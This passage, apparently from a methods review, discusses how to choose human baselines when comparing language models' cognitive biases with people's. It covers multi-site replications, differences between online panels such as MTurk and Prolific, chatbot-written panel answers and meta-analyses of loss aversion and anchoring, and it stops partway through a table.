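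Klein and colleagues describe the variation between sites as mostly slight, since only one effect had a tau above 0.20 and eight others were near 0.10. These numbers are easy to misread. As Olsson-Collentine and colleagues explain, Many Labs 2 converted nearly all its effects to correlations before analysing them, so the taus are in units of correlation. A correlation is about half the size of the matching d when effects are small, and less than half when they are large. On a rough conversion, the tau of the less-is-better effect rises from 0.10 to about 0.25, and that of the vase problem from 0.025 to about 0.05. True effects for less-is-better would then run from roughly 0.3 to 1.3. (Such conversions can distort the spread, as Olsson-Collentine and colleagues warn, so these values are only approximate.)

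Both Many Labs projects also checked whether some samples show larger effects in general, and found almost no sign of it. The effect under study predicted the size of a result far better than the sample did. So a laboratory can't use its participants' bias on one task to guess a human baseline for another.

### Why robust biases vary more

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues combined 68 effects from 13 preregistered projects of this kind, including both Many Labs projects. For 48 of the effects, they found no significant variation between sites. These effects may still have varied slightly, because the projects had on average only a 43% chance of detecting a small amount of variation. They had a 90% chance of detecting a medium amount.

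The variation they did find was mostly in the large effects. Among the 43 effects that compare two averages, effect size and tau had a correlation of 0.77, or 0.74 without the anchoring questions. The 22 effects in this group whose average could not be distinguished from zero had a mean tau of only 0.018.

One reason is that when a manipulation has no effect, differences between people cannot make the effect stronger or weaker. Similarly, differences in measurement noise change the average result from site to site only if there is a real effect. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues give the example of a true correlation of 0.50 that three sites observe as 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 because their measures are not equally noisy. If the true correlation were zero, all three would observe zero, apart from sampling error, however noisy their measures were.

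This makes it harder to compare models with people. Tests for models tend to use well-established biases, since a bias that people don't show would make a poor test of whether a model shares it. But well-established biases are often large, and the size of a large bias is more likely to depend on the sample. No single number is a good human baseline for anchoring on the height of Everest, whereas zero is a good baseline for flag priming almost anywhere.

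Large effects don't always vary more relative to their averages. Tau is about 18% of the average for the Chicago question and 17% for sunk cost. But comparing a model with people depends on the absolute gap between them. A model whose d is 0.4 above the human average would exceed practically every sample on sunk cost, but would be well inside the human range on the Everest question. The disease problem has a fairly large average and hardly any measured variation, which is why it helps to look up tau for the particular task.

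### What the sites had in common

The statistician Blakeley McShane and several co-authors instead take these projects as evidence that effects vary widely in psychology as a whole. As Olsson-Collentine and colleagues report the argument, effects should vary least in a preregistered project with a common protocol, so the tau from a multi-site replication is a lower bound on the variation in the field. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues reply that the sites still differ in their people and settings, so an effect that is sensitive to those differences should show some variation. McShane accepts that effects should vary much less in such projects than in ordinary meta-analyses.

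The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. A multi-site replication keeps the task fixed and estimates how much an effect changes when the people and the setting change, so it can't estimate what happens when someone rewrites the task, as most teams do when they build a test for models.

The Many Labs projects show how much the task can matter. The same samples answered four anchoring questions under the same protocol, yet the average effects differed by a factor of two. Many Labs 2 included another kind of anchoring, in which people estimated a new smartphone's sales after reading that it was called either the P97 or the P17. The effect was d = 0.30 in the original study and 0.04 in the replication. Average human anchoring effects in these two projects therefore range from 0.04 to 2.5, which is wider than the range across sites for any single question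 except the height of Everest. McShane's lower bound seems right for AI comparisons, which often set a model's score on a newly written anchoring test against "the" human anchoring effect.

#### Did Many Labs 2 test cultural differences?

The sites may also have been too similar to each other. Klein and colleagues scored each country on the five components of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), averaged the scores, and split the samples at the mean into more and less WEIRD groups. Only three of the 28 effects differed significantly between the groups.

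Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, in *A Problem in Theory and More*, object that the split makes little cultural sense. It groups Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay, and South Africa with China and India. It also classifies people by where they took the study, even though up to 61% of participants at the United Arab Emirates site were migrants.

Their more serious objection is that the samples barely differed. About 39% of participants were in the United States, and most of the others were students elsewhere. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used an index of cultural distance from the United States, based on the World Values Survey, on which the most distant countries score about 0.3. The average participant in Many Labs 2 scored 0.062, slightly below Germany's 0.069.

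To see what such a design could detect, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated thousands of projects with 60 samples each, drawn from the same mix of countries. In the most extreme version, an effect with a d of 0.35 in the United States fell to zero in the most distant countries. The two-group comparison detected this difference in only about 30% of projects, and the standard test for variation between sites detected it in 6%.

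This is a strong reason not to read Many Labs 2 as evidence that culture makes little difference, but it is much weaker evidence that culture matters. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the real data with their own index, the number of effects that varied significantly with culture rose only from three to four. They think the overall pattern fits at least a moderate cultural influence, but the simulation behind that reading gave every effect a d of 0.35, whereas the real effects ranged from zero to about 1.8. The Many Labs averages are good estimates for university students in mostly Western countries, but they don't establish how far the results apply to other people.

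### Replacing the original figure

The disease problem shows how these replications can change a conclusion about a model. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4o shifted by 41 points, which made it less biased than the 1981 students, who shifted by 50.

Now keep GPT-4o's 41 points and replace the 1981 figure with the average from Many Labs 1. That average is a d of 0.66, so it first has to be turned back into percentage points:

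- Multiplying 0.66 by 1.81, the standard deviation of the logistic curve, gives a difference in log odds of 1.20.
- This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.3.
- An odds ratio produces its largest gap in percentage points when the two percentages lie equally far above and below 50%. Here they would be about 64.5% and 35.5%, a gap of 29 points.

The human shift in the replication was therefore 29 points at most, so GPT-4o is now more biased than people by at least 12 points, although the model has not changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a shift of 27 points, was much less biased than people by the 1981 figure and is roughly level with them by the replication figure. The other four models were already above the 1981 figure and are further above the replication figure.

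The new conclusion about GPT-4o isn't certain. Its 41-point shift is an average over four stories, only one of them about a disease, and people might respond differently to the other three. The human samples may also vary more than they appear to. If tau were at the top of its confidence interval, some samples would have shifts of around 45 points, and GPT-4o would be more biased than the average sample but not than all of them.

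The anchoring effect was larger in the replications than in the original study, so a model whose effect fell between the two would look more biased than people by the original figure but less biased by the replication figures. Effects shrank much more often than they grew, though. A model that exactly reproduced the original effect sizes would look more biased than the people in the replications on 21 of the 28 effects in Many Labs 2.

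Where a multi-site replication exists, its average is usually a better human baseline than the original result. It comes from far more people, the organisers committed to reporting it before they knew the result, and it comes with an estimate of tau. The original may still be the better choice if the replication changed the task in a way that matters and the model received the original version. This applies to the anchoring questions, because a model that must first judge whether Everest is higher or lower than some number is doing the 1995 task, which the Many Labs participants never did.

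## How much the human effect depends on who is asked

The Many Labs averages come mainly from Western students, but teams that collect new human answers to compare with a model's often recruit from online panels, as Ge and colleagues did. Panel companies differ in how they find, screen and pay their members, and two of the most popular panels give very different human baselines on some biases.

### Eleven panels, one questionnaire

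In *Exposing omitted moderators* (2024), Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson report five preregistered studies with more than 11,000 people in total. The first study gave the same questionnaire to 6,438 people in 11 panels. Three are common in academic research: MTurk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs), CloudResearch and Prolific. Five came from commercial suppliers. Two were Prolific samples designed to match the United States and Britain on age, race and gender, and the last consisted of students who took part in person at a European university.

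Everyone answered the disease problem, a sunk-cost task and a less-is-better task. A fourth task measured the default effect, the tendency to stay with the option already selected. Participants decided whether to be organ donors, starting as either donors or non-donors. The fifth task tested whether a day that feels unusually warm makes people more concerned about climate change. It showed no effect on average and no variation between panels, and Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues dropped it from their later studies.

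The other four effects varied between panels, and no panel had the largest effect in every task. MTurk participants had a default effect of d = 0.76 and a framing effect of only 0.31. Among Prolific participants the order was reversed, with 0.29 for defaults and 0.96 for framing.

Now suppose that a model has a d of 0.6 on both tasks.

| Task | MTurk | Prolific | Model with d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
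| Default | 0.76 | 0.29 | less biased than MTurk, more biased than Prolific |
| Framing | 0.31 | 0.96 | more biased than MTurk, less biased than Prolific |

A team that recruited on MTurk would report that the model resists defaults better than people do but is more easily swayed by wording, while a team that recruited on Prolific would report the reverse. Both reports would be correct as long as they specified which people were tested. A team that averaged the two panels would get human effects of about 0.53 and 0.64, and would conclude that the model is about as biased as people on both tasks.

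Sampling error can't explain most of this. The study averaged about 585 people per panel, which gives each human d a standard error of roughly 0.09. The model's gap of 0.16 from MTurk on the default task could be chance, but the other three gaps are about 0.3 or more. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues also ran a second study with 1,057 new people from MTurk and Prolific, and the reversal appeared again.

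Across all 11 panels, the correlation between the framing effect and the default effect was −0.25, which is weak for so few panels. These two panels therefore don't support a general rule that panels with large framing effects have small default effects.

### Why attention strengthens one bias and weakens another

Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues trace the differences to four moderators that most studies don't measure. The first is fluid intelligence, the ability to work through new problems, which they measured at first with numeracy questions and trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. The second is crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge. The first study used education as a stand-in for it, and later studies used vocabulary tests. The third is attentiveness, which they measured by the time people spent on each task. The fourth is experience, or familiarity with the task,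 which they measured by asking people whether they had seen it before.

MTurk and Prolific participants differ in attentiveness and, much more, in experience. Measured in standard deviations from the overall average, MTurk participants scored −0.23 on attentiveness and 1.33 on experience, compared with 0.25 and −0.03 for Prolific participants. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues cite an estimate that MTurk has only about 7,300 active members, who report having done more than 300 experimental tasks.

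Attentive people showed larger framing effects and smaller default effects, while experienced people showed the opposite. MTurk's members are less attentive and more experienced than Prolific's, and both differences tend to make the framing effect smaller and the default effect larger on MTurk.

The result for attentiveness makes sense because carelessness can reduce measured bias on one task and increase it on another. Someone who skims the disease problem may not notice whether the text describes lives saved or deaths, so the wording can't influence their choice. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2021), in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, cite an earlier experiment in which people who failed an attention check showed a framing effect of about zero. On the organ-donor task, by contrast, someone who skims and clicks through leaves the preset answer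 in place, which the task counts as bias.

In a 2024 article from Rotterdam School of Management, Krefeld-Schwalb says that more intelligent people were more strongly affected by whether a choice was worded as a loss or a win. A small framing effect in a human sample is therefore not a sign of clear thinking. A model described as "more biased than people" on this task may have been compared with people who hardly read the question.

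Attention doesn't fully explain the differences between panels. Only 64% of participants in the first study passed both attention checks, but the panels still differed when Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues left out people who had failed. In the fifth study, they asked people which version of each task they had seen. Attentive people and those who scored higher on either kind of intelligence were better at identifying the version, while experienced people were worse. The four moderators still predicted how people responded after the researchers accounted for these differences.

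#### How much the four moderators explain

The 2023 manuscript of the paper reports several figures for this, which measure different things. In the first study, adding the moderators to the statistical model reduced the differences between panels in average answers by 58%. Those averages include such measures as how often a panel chooses the sure option under either wording, which is not a bias. Differences between panels in the size of the effects fell by 29%, and tau squared fell by 18%. An 18% drop in tau squared is only about a 9% drop in tau, so a team that measured all four moderators and adjusted for them would still have been left with about nine-tenths of the spread.

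The moderators reduced panel differences more in the later studies. In the fifth, which used improved tests of both kinds of intelligence, they reduced them by 80%. But this figure combines differences in average answers with differences in effects, and the study covered three panels instead of 11. It therefore doesn't show that the moderators would remove most of the variation in a bias across a wide range of panels.

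The moderators explained more than age, gender and education did, and more than personality did. So a human sample that matches the national population on age and gender may still have an unusual level of bias if its members are unusually attentive or have seen the task many times.

### The disease problem on five platforms

Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025), in *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, provide an independent check on the framing result. In early 2021 they gave the disease problem to about 400 US residents on each of five platforms. These were MTurk, Prolific, a panel from the survey company Qualtrics, and two versions of Pollfish, which reaches people through phone apps. Only one version of Pollfish applied the company's automatic quality filter.

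They report the effect as Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. When the two groups are equal in size and about half of all participants choose each option, V equals the raw shift, so a V of 0.50 means a shift of 50 percentage points. The last column below gives d, converted from V with the formula that treats choices as 0 and 1.

| Platform | V, everyone | V, passed every attention check | Approximate d, everyone |
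|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 0.505 | 0.524 | 1.17 |
| Pollfish, filtered | 0.390 | 0.374 | 0.85 |
| MTurk | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.76 |
| Qualtrics | 0.236 | 0.334 | 0.49 |
| Pollfish, unfiltered | 0.211 | 0.282 | 0.43 |

The Prolific participants were as biased as the students in the original 1981 study, for whom the same formula gives d = 1.16. Someone who looked only at Prolific would have concluded that the classic effect had not shrunk. Among people on the unfiltered version of Pollfish, the effect was well under half its original size.

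GPT-4o's shift of 41 points in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment is smaller than the shift on Prolific, which was roughly 50 points, and at least slightly larger than the shift on each of the other four platforms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a shift of 27 points, would be less biased than people on three of the platforms and more biased than people on the other two.

Part of the variation comes from inattention. When Esch and colleagues kept only people who had passed all three attention checks, the effect rose on Qualtrics and unfiltered Pollfish, and the gap between Qualtrics and MTurk almost disappeared. Prolific still differed from all the others. Inattention doesn't explain well why the effect was larger on Prolific than on MTurk, because people on the two panels passed about the same number of checks. Experience with the task would explain it better, but Esch and colleagues didn't test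 that.

The filtered version of Pollfish had a V nearly twice as high as the other version, which suggests that a company's procedures can matter as much as whom it recruits. The filter alone may not explain the difference, because the versions also used different survey software and cost researchers different amounts per response ($3.00 and $0.95).

Even samples from the same panel can give different baselines. The framing effect among MTurk participants was about d = 0.76 in this study and 0.31 in the first study by Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues. Different formulas for d would not normally produce such a large gap. How each team recruited on MTurk may partly explain it. *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples* reports that MTurk participants paid less attention than Prolific participants in two experiments, and that higher pay and stricter reputation requirements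 reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

Types of panel also differ in their members' basic abilities. According to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, middle-aged members of market-research panels did worse than middle-aged people from platforms such as MTurk and Prolific on tests of vocabulary, processing speed, memory and sustained attention. If attention and intelligence strengthen framing, market-research panels should show less of it, as the Qualtrics sample did.

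### Students and the general public

Online panels consist of people who chose to join them. To learn about the population as a whole, researchers need to draw people at random and then persuade them to take part, which costs much more. *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics* (2019) tested seven well-known effects this way, in representative samples of American adults. Two concerned how other people's views change someone's opinion, and five the mental shortcuts people use in judgements.

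Six of the seven effects appeared in the general public. The seventh, which concerns how easily examples come to mind, had not replicated in students either. Student results were therefore a good guide to the direction of these effects in the general public but not to their size, since the six effects were on average notably smaller than in meta-analyses of student studies.

Some of that difference could come from publication bias, since journals may have printed mainly the student studies with large effects. But within the new sample, the effects were also strongest among adults who were demographically similar to college students. Selective publication of older studies can't explain that pattern, so the people themselves seem to differ.

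A student baseline for comparison with a model is therefore probably too high to represent American adults on effects of this kind. Applying the same correction to every bias would be risky, because the default effect fell as attentiveness rose, and the students in the 11-panel study were the most attentive group.

### How a panel changes over time

A baseline can also go out of date because the panel changes. Between March and July 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Peyton and colleagues ran 33 replications of 12 published experiments. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a week through Lucid, a marketplace that sells access to respondents from many suppliers, and used quotas to approximate the US census.

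Nearly all the experiments gave results in the same direction as before. Even during a real epidemic, people took more risks with the disease problem when it was worded in terms of deaths. But the effects were smaller, averaging 73% of their earlier size among the estimates that went in the expected direction.

That average combines very different results. One of the 12 studies supplied 41 of the 65 estimates, and these came to 87% of their earlier size. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary immigrants whose job, education and other features vary at random. The other 24 estimates, from experiments more like those in bias research, averaged only 49%. If people's framing effect had a d of 0.66 before the pandemic, a sample at 49% of that would show 0.32, and the same model with a d of 0.5 would be less biased than the first group but more biased than the second.

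Peyton and colleagues think that inattention explains part of the drop. Suppose that a share $a$ of participants read the material and the rest ignore it and show no effect. Then, approximately,

$$d_{\text{sample}} = a \times d_{\text{attentive}}$$

Other researchers had found that about 70% of Lucid respondents passed attention checks in those months. Inattention on that scale could account for the whole average drop, since dividing 73% by 0.70 gives 104%. It would account for only part of the drop in the ordinary experiments, where dividing 49% by 0.70 gives 70%. The calculation also assumes that everyone paid attention before the pandemic, which Peyton and colleagues consider unlikely.

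One of their replications tested whether a text about government could change people's trust in government. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations among people who passed an attention check and 0.08 among those who failed. Only 19% passed, compared with 87% on MTurk in 2017. In a separate Lucid survey that October, about half the respondents said they had arrived from an online game, and those respondents were less than half as likely as the others to pass a simple check. The census quotas did not prevent this, because they balance a sample on demographics, not on whether people read the questions.

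Some panels are more stable. The research blog Data Colada describes 50 studies that its writers ran twice on MTurk, two years apart, with similar results. A human baseline from a few years ago may therefore still be good, but a team that relies on one should check whether the panel has changed where it recruits people.

### The dispute over how much people differ

Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues conclude that effects vary more between samples than earlier work had suggested. Holzmeister and colleagues' comparison of populations, designs and analysts, published in the same journal a few months later, finds much less variation between samples. It draws on 70 effects from multi-site replications, 11 sets of results for different designs and five for different analysts.

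Holzmeister and colleagues express the spread mainly through a heterogeneity factor,

$$H = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

where σ is the standard error of a typical study. H is the number by which a researcher should multiply a study's standard error so that it also covers the variation between true effects. The median was 1.08 for populations, 3.36 for designs and 4.08 for analysts. On these figures, someone who wants a result to hold for other populations needs to widen the confidence interval by only 8%, while someone who wants it to hold for other designs needs to more than triple it.

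H, like I-squared, depends on how large the studies are, so comparing median taus is fairer. The median tau is 0.23 for designs, about four times the 0.06 for populations.

Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) reply in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that how much populations appear to differ depends on which ones a study covers. The multi-site projects compared mostly similar people. Measuring 70 classes of ten-year-olds would show little variation in height between classes, and it would not show how height changes with age. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made much the same objection to the cultural comparisons in Many Labs 2.

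Holzmeister and colleagues had already warned that their samples came mostly from Western universities and that many of the effects were close to zero, which leaves less room for variation. So the two sides disagree more about what "population" should mean when someone quotes a median tau of 0.06 than about the data.

That median is too low for framing in online panels. If the true effects varied with a tau of 0.06, two panels of about 585 people would almost never differ by 0.65, as MTurk and Prolific did. After allowing for sampling error, the d values from the five platforms in the study by Esch and colleagues give a tau of nearly 0.3, or about 0.2 among people who passed every attention check. Five platforms are too few to estimate tau precisely, but even the lower figure is more than three times 0.06 and close to the median for designs.

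Evidence from panels can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the platform. Differences between panels may reflect who joins, but also how a company screens its members, what it pays them and how many studies they have already done. Someone who is careless on MTurk might be careful in a laboratory. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues also chose panels to create variation, and they mostly tested well-established effects, which tend to vary more than weak ones. Their results therefore don't give a typical tau for psychology as a whole.

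This makes a large practical difference to a team with a new human sample. If the team used students and its claim is about students at similar universities, the small population figure from Holzmeister and colleagues is reasonable. If it recruited on Prolific and its claim is about people who take online studies, it should allow for about 0.2 or 0.3 on framing. Neither set of data shows how far a result extends to groups that rarely take part in studies, such as people without internet access.

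### Answers that a model wrote

Peyton and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and Esch and colleagues in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Panel members can now paste a question into a chatbot or have an AI agent complete the whole study. If some do, newer human baselines include answers from the kind of system they are meant to be compared with.

The effect on the baseline differs from that of inattention. An inattentive person contributes little or no framing effect, while a model contributes its own. If a share $p$ of the answers in both conditions comes from a model, the observed raw shift is

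$$s_{\text{observed}} = (1-p)\,s_{\text{human}} + p\,s_{\text{model}}$$

Llama 4 Maverick shifted by 79 points in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, while the Many Labs 1 average allows a human shift of at most 29 points. If people shift by 29 points but Maverick wrote a fifth of the "human" answers, the measured human shift rises to 39 points, and the difference between Maverick and people appears to be 40 points instead of 50. Whenever the model being tested also wrote some of the human answers, the apparent difference shrinks by a fraction $p$, the share of answers it wrote. The difference can't change sign, so the model looks more like people than it is.

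The conclusion can reverse when a different model wrote some of the supposedly human answers. GPT-4o's shift of 41 points is larger than the human shift of 29. But if more than 24% of the answers came from Maverick, the observed baseline would exceed 41, and GPT-4o would appear less biased than people. Answers from a model that ignores wording, as the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' experiment almost did, would instead lower the baseline and make other models look more biased.

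Attention checks do little to keep out answers from a model, because a model that processes the whole text will usually pass them. They can even increase the model's share of the answers. For example, if 60 of 100 answers come from attentive people, 30 from inattentive people and 10 from a model, removing only the 30 answers from inattentive people raises the model's share from 10% to about 14%.

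A team could instead test some people in a supervised room without access to a chatbot and compare their answers with the panel's. Similar results would be some reassurance that chatbot use had not distorted the panel's results. A difference would be harder to interpret, since people who come to a laboratory and people who join a panel are likely to differ in attentiveness and experience even if none of the answers came from a chatbot.

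## How meta-analyses of the same bias reach different human averages

Meta-analyses of the same bias can disagree about the human average. In three meta-analyses of loss aversion, the averages range from strongly loss averse to almost neutral. A team may prefer to compare its model with an average over many studies because panels, student samples and classic experiments give different human baselines, but the baseline can also change with the choice of meta-analysis.

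### Three averages for loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Researchers usually express its strength as a coefficient, λ (lambda), from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. A common version of the theory gives a gain or loss of size x these values:

$$v(x) = x^{\alpha}, \qquad v(-x) = -\lambda x^{\alpha}$$

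Here α determines how much each further dollar adds, and researchers often set it to 1 for small sums. λ is then the possible win divided by the possible loss in a coin toss that a person finds only just acceptable. Someone who will risk $10 only for a chance to win at least $20 has a λ of 2. The norm for small sums is a λ of 1, since winning or losing $10 changes a person's wealth by the same amount.

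*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the three meta-analyses, covers 607 estimates from 150 articles and gives an average loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.96. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a λ of 1.31 in data from 17 articles. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data that Brown and colleagues had collected, looking at gambles with equal-sized gains and losses that were not presented in order of size. The average λ for these gambles was 1.07, which was not significantly different from 1, according to *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026).

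Suppose a model has a λ of 1.5, so that it needs a possible win of $15 before it will risk $10.

| Meta-analysis | Average λ | Win needed to risk $10 | Model with λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | $19.60 | less loss averse than people |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | $13.10 | more loss averse than people |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | $10.70 | more loss averse than people |

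Even the first average is compatible with the opposite conclusion, because results vary so much around it. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the working paper of the same analysis, reports a tau (the standard deviation of true averages across papers) of 0.74. Under the skewed distribution that the working paper assumes, about 95% of papers would have a true average between 0.9 and 3.8, and about 30% would have one below 1.5.

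### How a moderator meta-analysis works

A moderator meta-analysis tries to explain such variation by relating each study's result to features of its task and its participants. It adds these features to the random-effects model:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1i} + \beta_2 x_{2i} + u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

As before, $y_i$ is the effect observed in study $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is its sampling error. Each $x$ is a feature of the study, often coded as 1 if the study has it and 0 if it doesn't. The term $u_i$ is now only the variation that these features don't explain.

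Suppose $x_1$ is 1 when a study lists its gambles in order of increasing loss, and $x_2$ is 1 when it samples the general public instead of students. If $\beta_0$ is 1.2, $\beta_1$ is 0.3 and $\beta_2$ is 0.2, the expected λ is 1.2 for students who see unordered gambles and 1.7 for members of the public who see ordered ones. The coefficient of 0.3 is the average difference in λ between studies with and without ordered lists, among studies that sample the same population.

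That difference may not be caused by ordering. Researchers who use ordered lists may also tend to use larger sums or simpler instructions, and if nobody has coded those features, $\beta_1$ includes part of their effect. Even if each study assigned its participants to conditions at random, the studies were not randomly assigned to use ordered or unordered lists. Measuring the effect of ordering requires an experiment that randomly gives some people an ordered list and others an unordered one.

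Brown and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this regression and found that estimates of λ were higher in field experiments than in laboratory experiments, and higher in general samples than among university students. Surveys gave lower estimates than choices between gambles. Whether the rewards were money or something else made no detectable difference.

All the coded features together explained only 14.4% of the variance between estimates, equivalent to reducing their standard deviation by about 7%. The features with reported coefficients do not include the two that Yechiam and Zeif used, the order of the gambles and the balance between gains and losses. These two could therefore still have a large effect, despite the finding that few study characteristics matter much.

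### Why the three averages differ

The three teams had different criteria for which studies to average. Brown and colleagues looked for every empirical paper that estimated a coefficient of loss aversion, including work on stock prices, game shows and farmers. One of their 185 studies used monkeys. Walasek and colleagues included only published experiments on gambles that mixed gains with losses and whose raw data they could reanalyse.

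They also calculated λ differently. Walasek and colleagues fitted one version of prospect theory to all their data, while Brown and colleagues used each estimate as its paper reported it. Some of those papers gave the mean of the participants' individual coefficients and others the median. In 85 cases where a paper gave both, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A few people with very high coefficients can pull a mean up, but Zeif and Yechiam (2022) point out in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that the mean is skewed upward even without such people. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains and another does the reverse, their coefficients are 2 and 0.5, and the mean is 1.25, although the two people are equally far from neutral in opposite directions.

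#### Changing the task one step at a time

Zeif and Yechiam directly tested the influence of the task. Many experiments offer a series of coin tosses with the same possible win and increasing possible losses, and record where each person stops accepting. In one earlier experiment, an investment could win $100 or lose $10, $25, $50 or $100. Only the last loss is as large as the gain. If people picked their stopping point at random, their mean λ would be about 3.5. People may also treat a list of increasing losses like a multiple-choice question and accept only the best deal.

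In their first study, 400 people from Prolific considered tosses with a win of 6 and losses of 2 to 7. A random half saw the losses in rising order, and the others saw them in random order. In the second study, 401 people saw losses of 4 to 8, spread evenly around the win, always in random order. Half could accept or reject each toss, and the rest chose between the toss and getting nothing.

| Possible losses | Order | Response | Mean λ |
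|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | rising | accept or reject | 1.59 |
| 2 to 7 | random | accept or reject | 1.32 |
| 4 to 8 | random | accept or reject | 1.00 |
| 4 to 8 | random | toss or nothing | 0.84 |

The model with a λ of 1.5 is slightly less loss averse than the people who saw the rising list and more loss averse than the other three groups. Each study assigned people to groups at random, so unless the difference is due to chance, the rising order raised λ from 1.32 to 1.59. The order may not have this effect in every task, since it made no detectable difference when the same people answered the investment questions.

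The drop from 1.32 to 1.00 is harder to interpret because it compares two studies and the new list also limits how high λ can go. Zeif and Yechiam divided the win by the smallest loss a person refused. Someone who refuses every toss therefore gets 6/2 = 3 on the first list but only 6/4 = 1.5 on the second, so the second list can lower the average even if people are equally loss-averse. But people's choices also changed. Across both versions of each study, 22.8% accepted the toss that could win or lose 6 in the first study and 50.7% did in the second, and the limit on λ doesn't affect those percentages.

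Measured loss aversion also depends on the amount of money at stake. With balanced gambles in random order, λ averaged 1.16 when the losses averaged $40 and 1.54 when the sums were around $100. The same model would therefore be about as loss averse as people tested with $100 at stake, but much more loss averse than people tested with $6 at stake.

Earlier studies of balanced gambles had similar results. Lejarraga and Hertwig cite a review in which only four of 24 found loss-averse choices. Walasek and Stewart (2014) varied the range of gains and losses that people saw. Loss aversion appeared when gains ran up to $40 and losses only to $20, disappeared when the ranges were equal, and reversed in some conditions. André and de Langhe (2021) dispute this interpretation. People in the different conditions also faced different gambles, so a change in measured loss aversion (λ) need not mean that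 their attitude to losses had changed.

The figure of 1.07 is an estimate for one kind of gamble, not the true human value. Outside the laboratory, people often face losses that are large or unlike the gains on offer, so a model that advises people on their savings should not be judged against their behaviour in a $6 coin toss.

### Anchoring and framing

Researchers have no measure like λ that they use for anchoring across tasks, and meta-analyses of anchoring cover different kinds of judgment, such as negotiations, prices people are willing to pay, and numerical estimates in general. An average from one of these is not necessarily a suitable baseline for another. Even the four general-knowledge questions in Many Labs 1 produced very different average anchoring effects.

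The way people give their answers may matter even more. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four experiments with a total of 898 people. In two, people made ordinary numerical estimates, such as river lengths, and showed clear anchoring. In the third, they gave distances between cities on a visual scale, and the results were mixed. In the fourth, they judged whether a grid contained more b's or d's, and there was no anchoring effect. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the response format may not be the whole explanation.

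Tests for models often replace open questions with fixed scales. Kraishan, for example, used anchoring scenarios with an 11-point scale, so a human average from studies with open numerical answers could be far too high a baseline for them.

Röseler and colleagues mainly tested whether people rely more on an anchor when they have less time. None of the four experiments found this. In the river experiment, people with a time limit answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more pressed than the others, which weakens the evidence from that experiment. Earlier studies of time pressure had given mixed results, and none of them was preregistered.

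The river experiment also shows why a meta-analysis has to distinguish between two kinds of design. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one condition. Here each person saw high anchors for some rivers and low anchors for others, which is a within-subjects design. Estimates were 1,567 km higher with the high anchors. Dividing by the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two conditions gives an effect of 1.18. But d, as used for between-subjects studies, divides by the standard deviation of the responses themselves. If the two conditions have equally variable responses with a correlation of r, then

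$$d = d_{\text{within}} \sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

The effect of 1.18 becomes a d of 0.74 if the correlation is 0.8, and 1.49 if it is 0.2. A model with a d of 1.0 could therefore appear more or less biased than the same people, depending on a correlation that many papers don't report.

Framing studies also differ in whether each person sees one version of the problem or both. Someone who reads both versions of the disease problem may notice that the numbers match and answer consistently. A model that gets each version in a separate session can't notice this, so people who saw only one version are the better comparison.

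A meta-analysis can also mislead by pooling tasks on which the same moderator has opposite effects. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* found that a complex dialogue increased the framing effect on one task and reduced it on another. A regression with a single coefficient for complexity would average the two and might show almost no effect, so it would need a separate coefficient for each task to detect both. No regression can adjust for features the original papers didn't measure, which usually include participants' attentiveness and experience with the task.

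### Correcting for missing studies

Averages can also be too high because of publication bias, which inflates the published results of small studies more than those of large ones. One common correction uses this pattern. It plots each study's effect against its standard error, fits a line, and extends the line to a standard error of zero:

$$y_i = b_0 + b_1 \, SE_i + e_i$$

The slope $b_1$ shows how much larger the effects are in less precise studies. The intercept $b_0$ is the expected effect in a study large enough to have no sampling error. A variant uses the squared standard error, which gives a curve that flattens among large studies. Methodologists recommend the variant when the straight line indicates a real effect, because the line then tends to underestimate that effect.

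The results can depend heavily on how an analyst applies the method, as happened with ease of retrieval. In the standard experiment, people recall either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour and then rate how assertive they are. Recalling many examples is hard, and people are supposed to take that as a sign that they aren't very assertive. Weingarten and Hutchinson's 2018 meta-analysis found a d of about 0.4 even after correcting for publication bias.

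*Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a post on the psychology replication blog Replication Index, reanalysed the same data. The estimates below are converted from the post's correlation scale to d.

| Analysis of the same studies | Average d |
|---|---|
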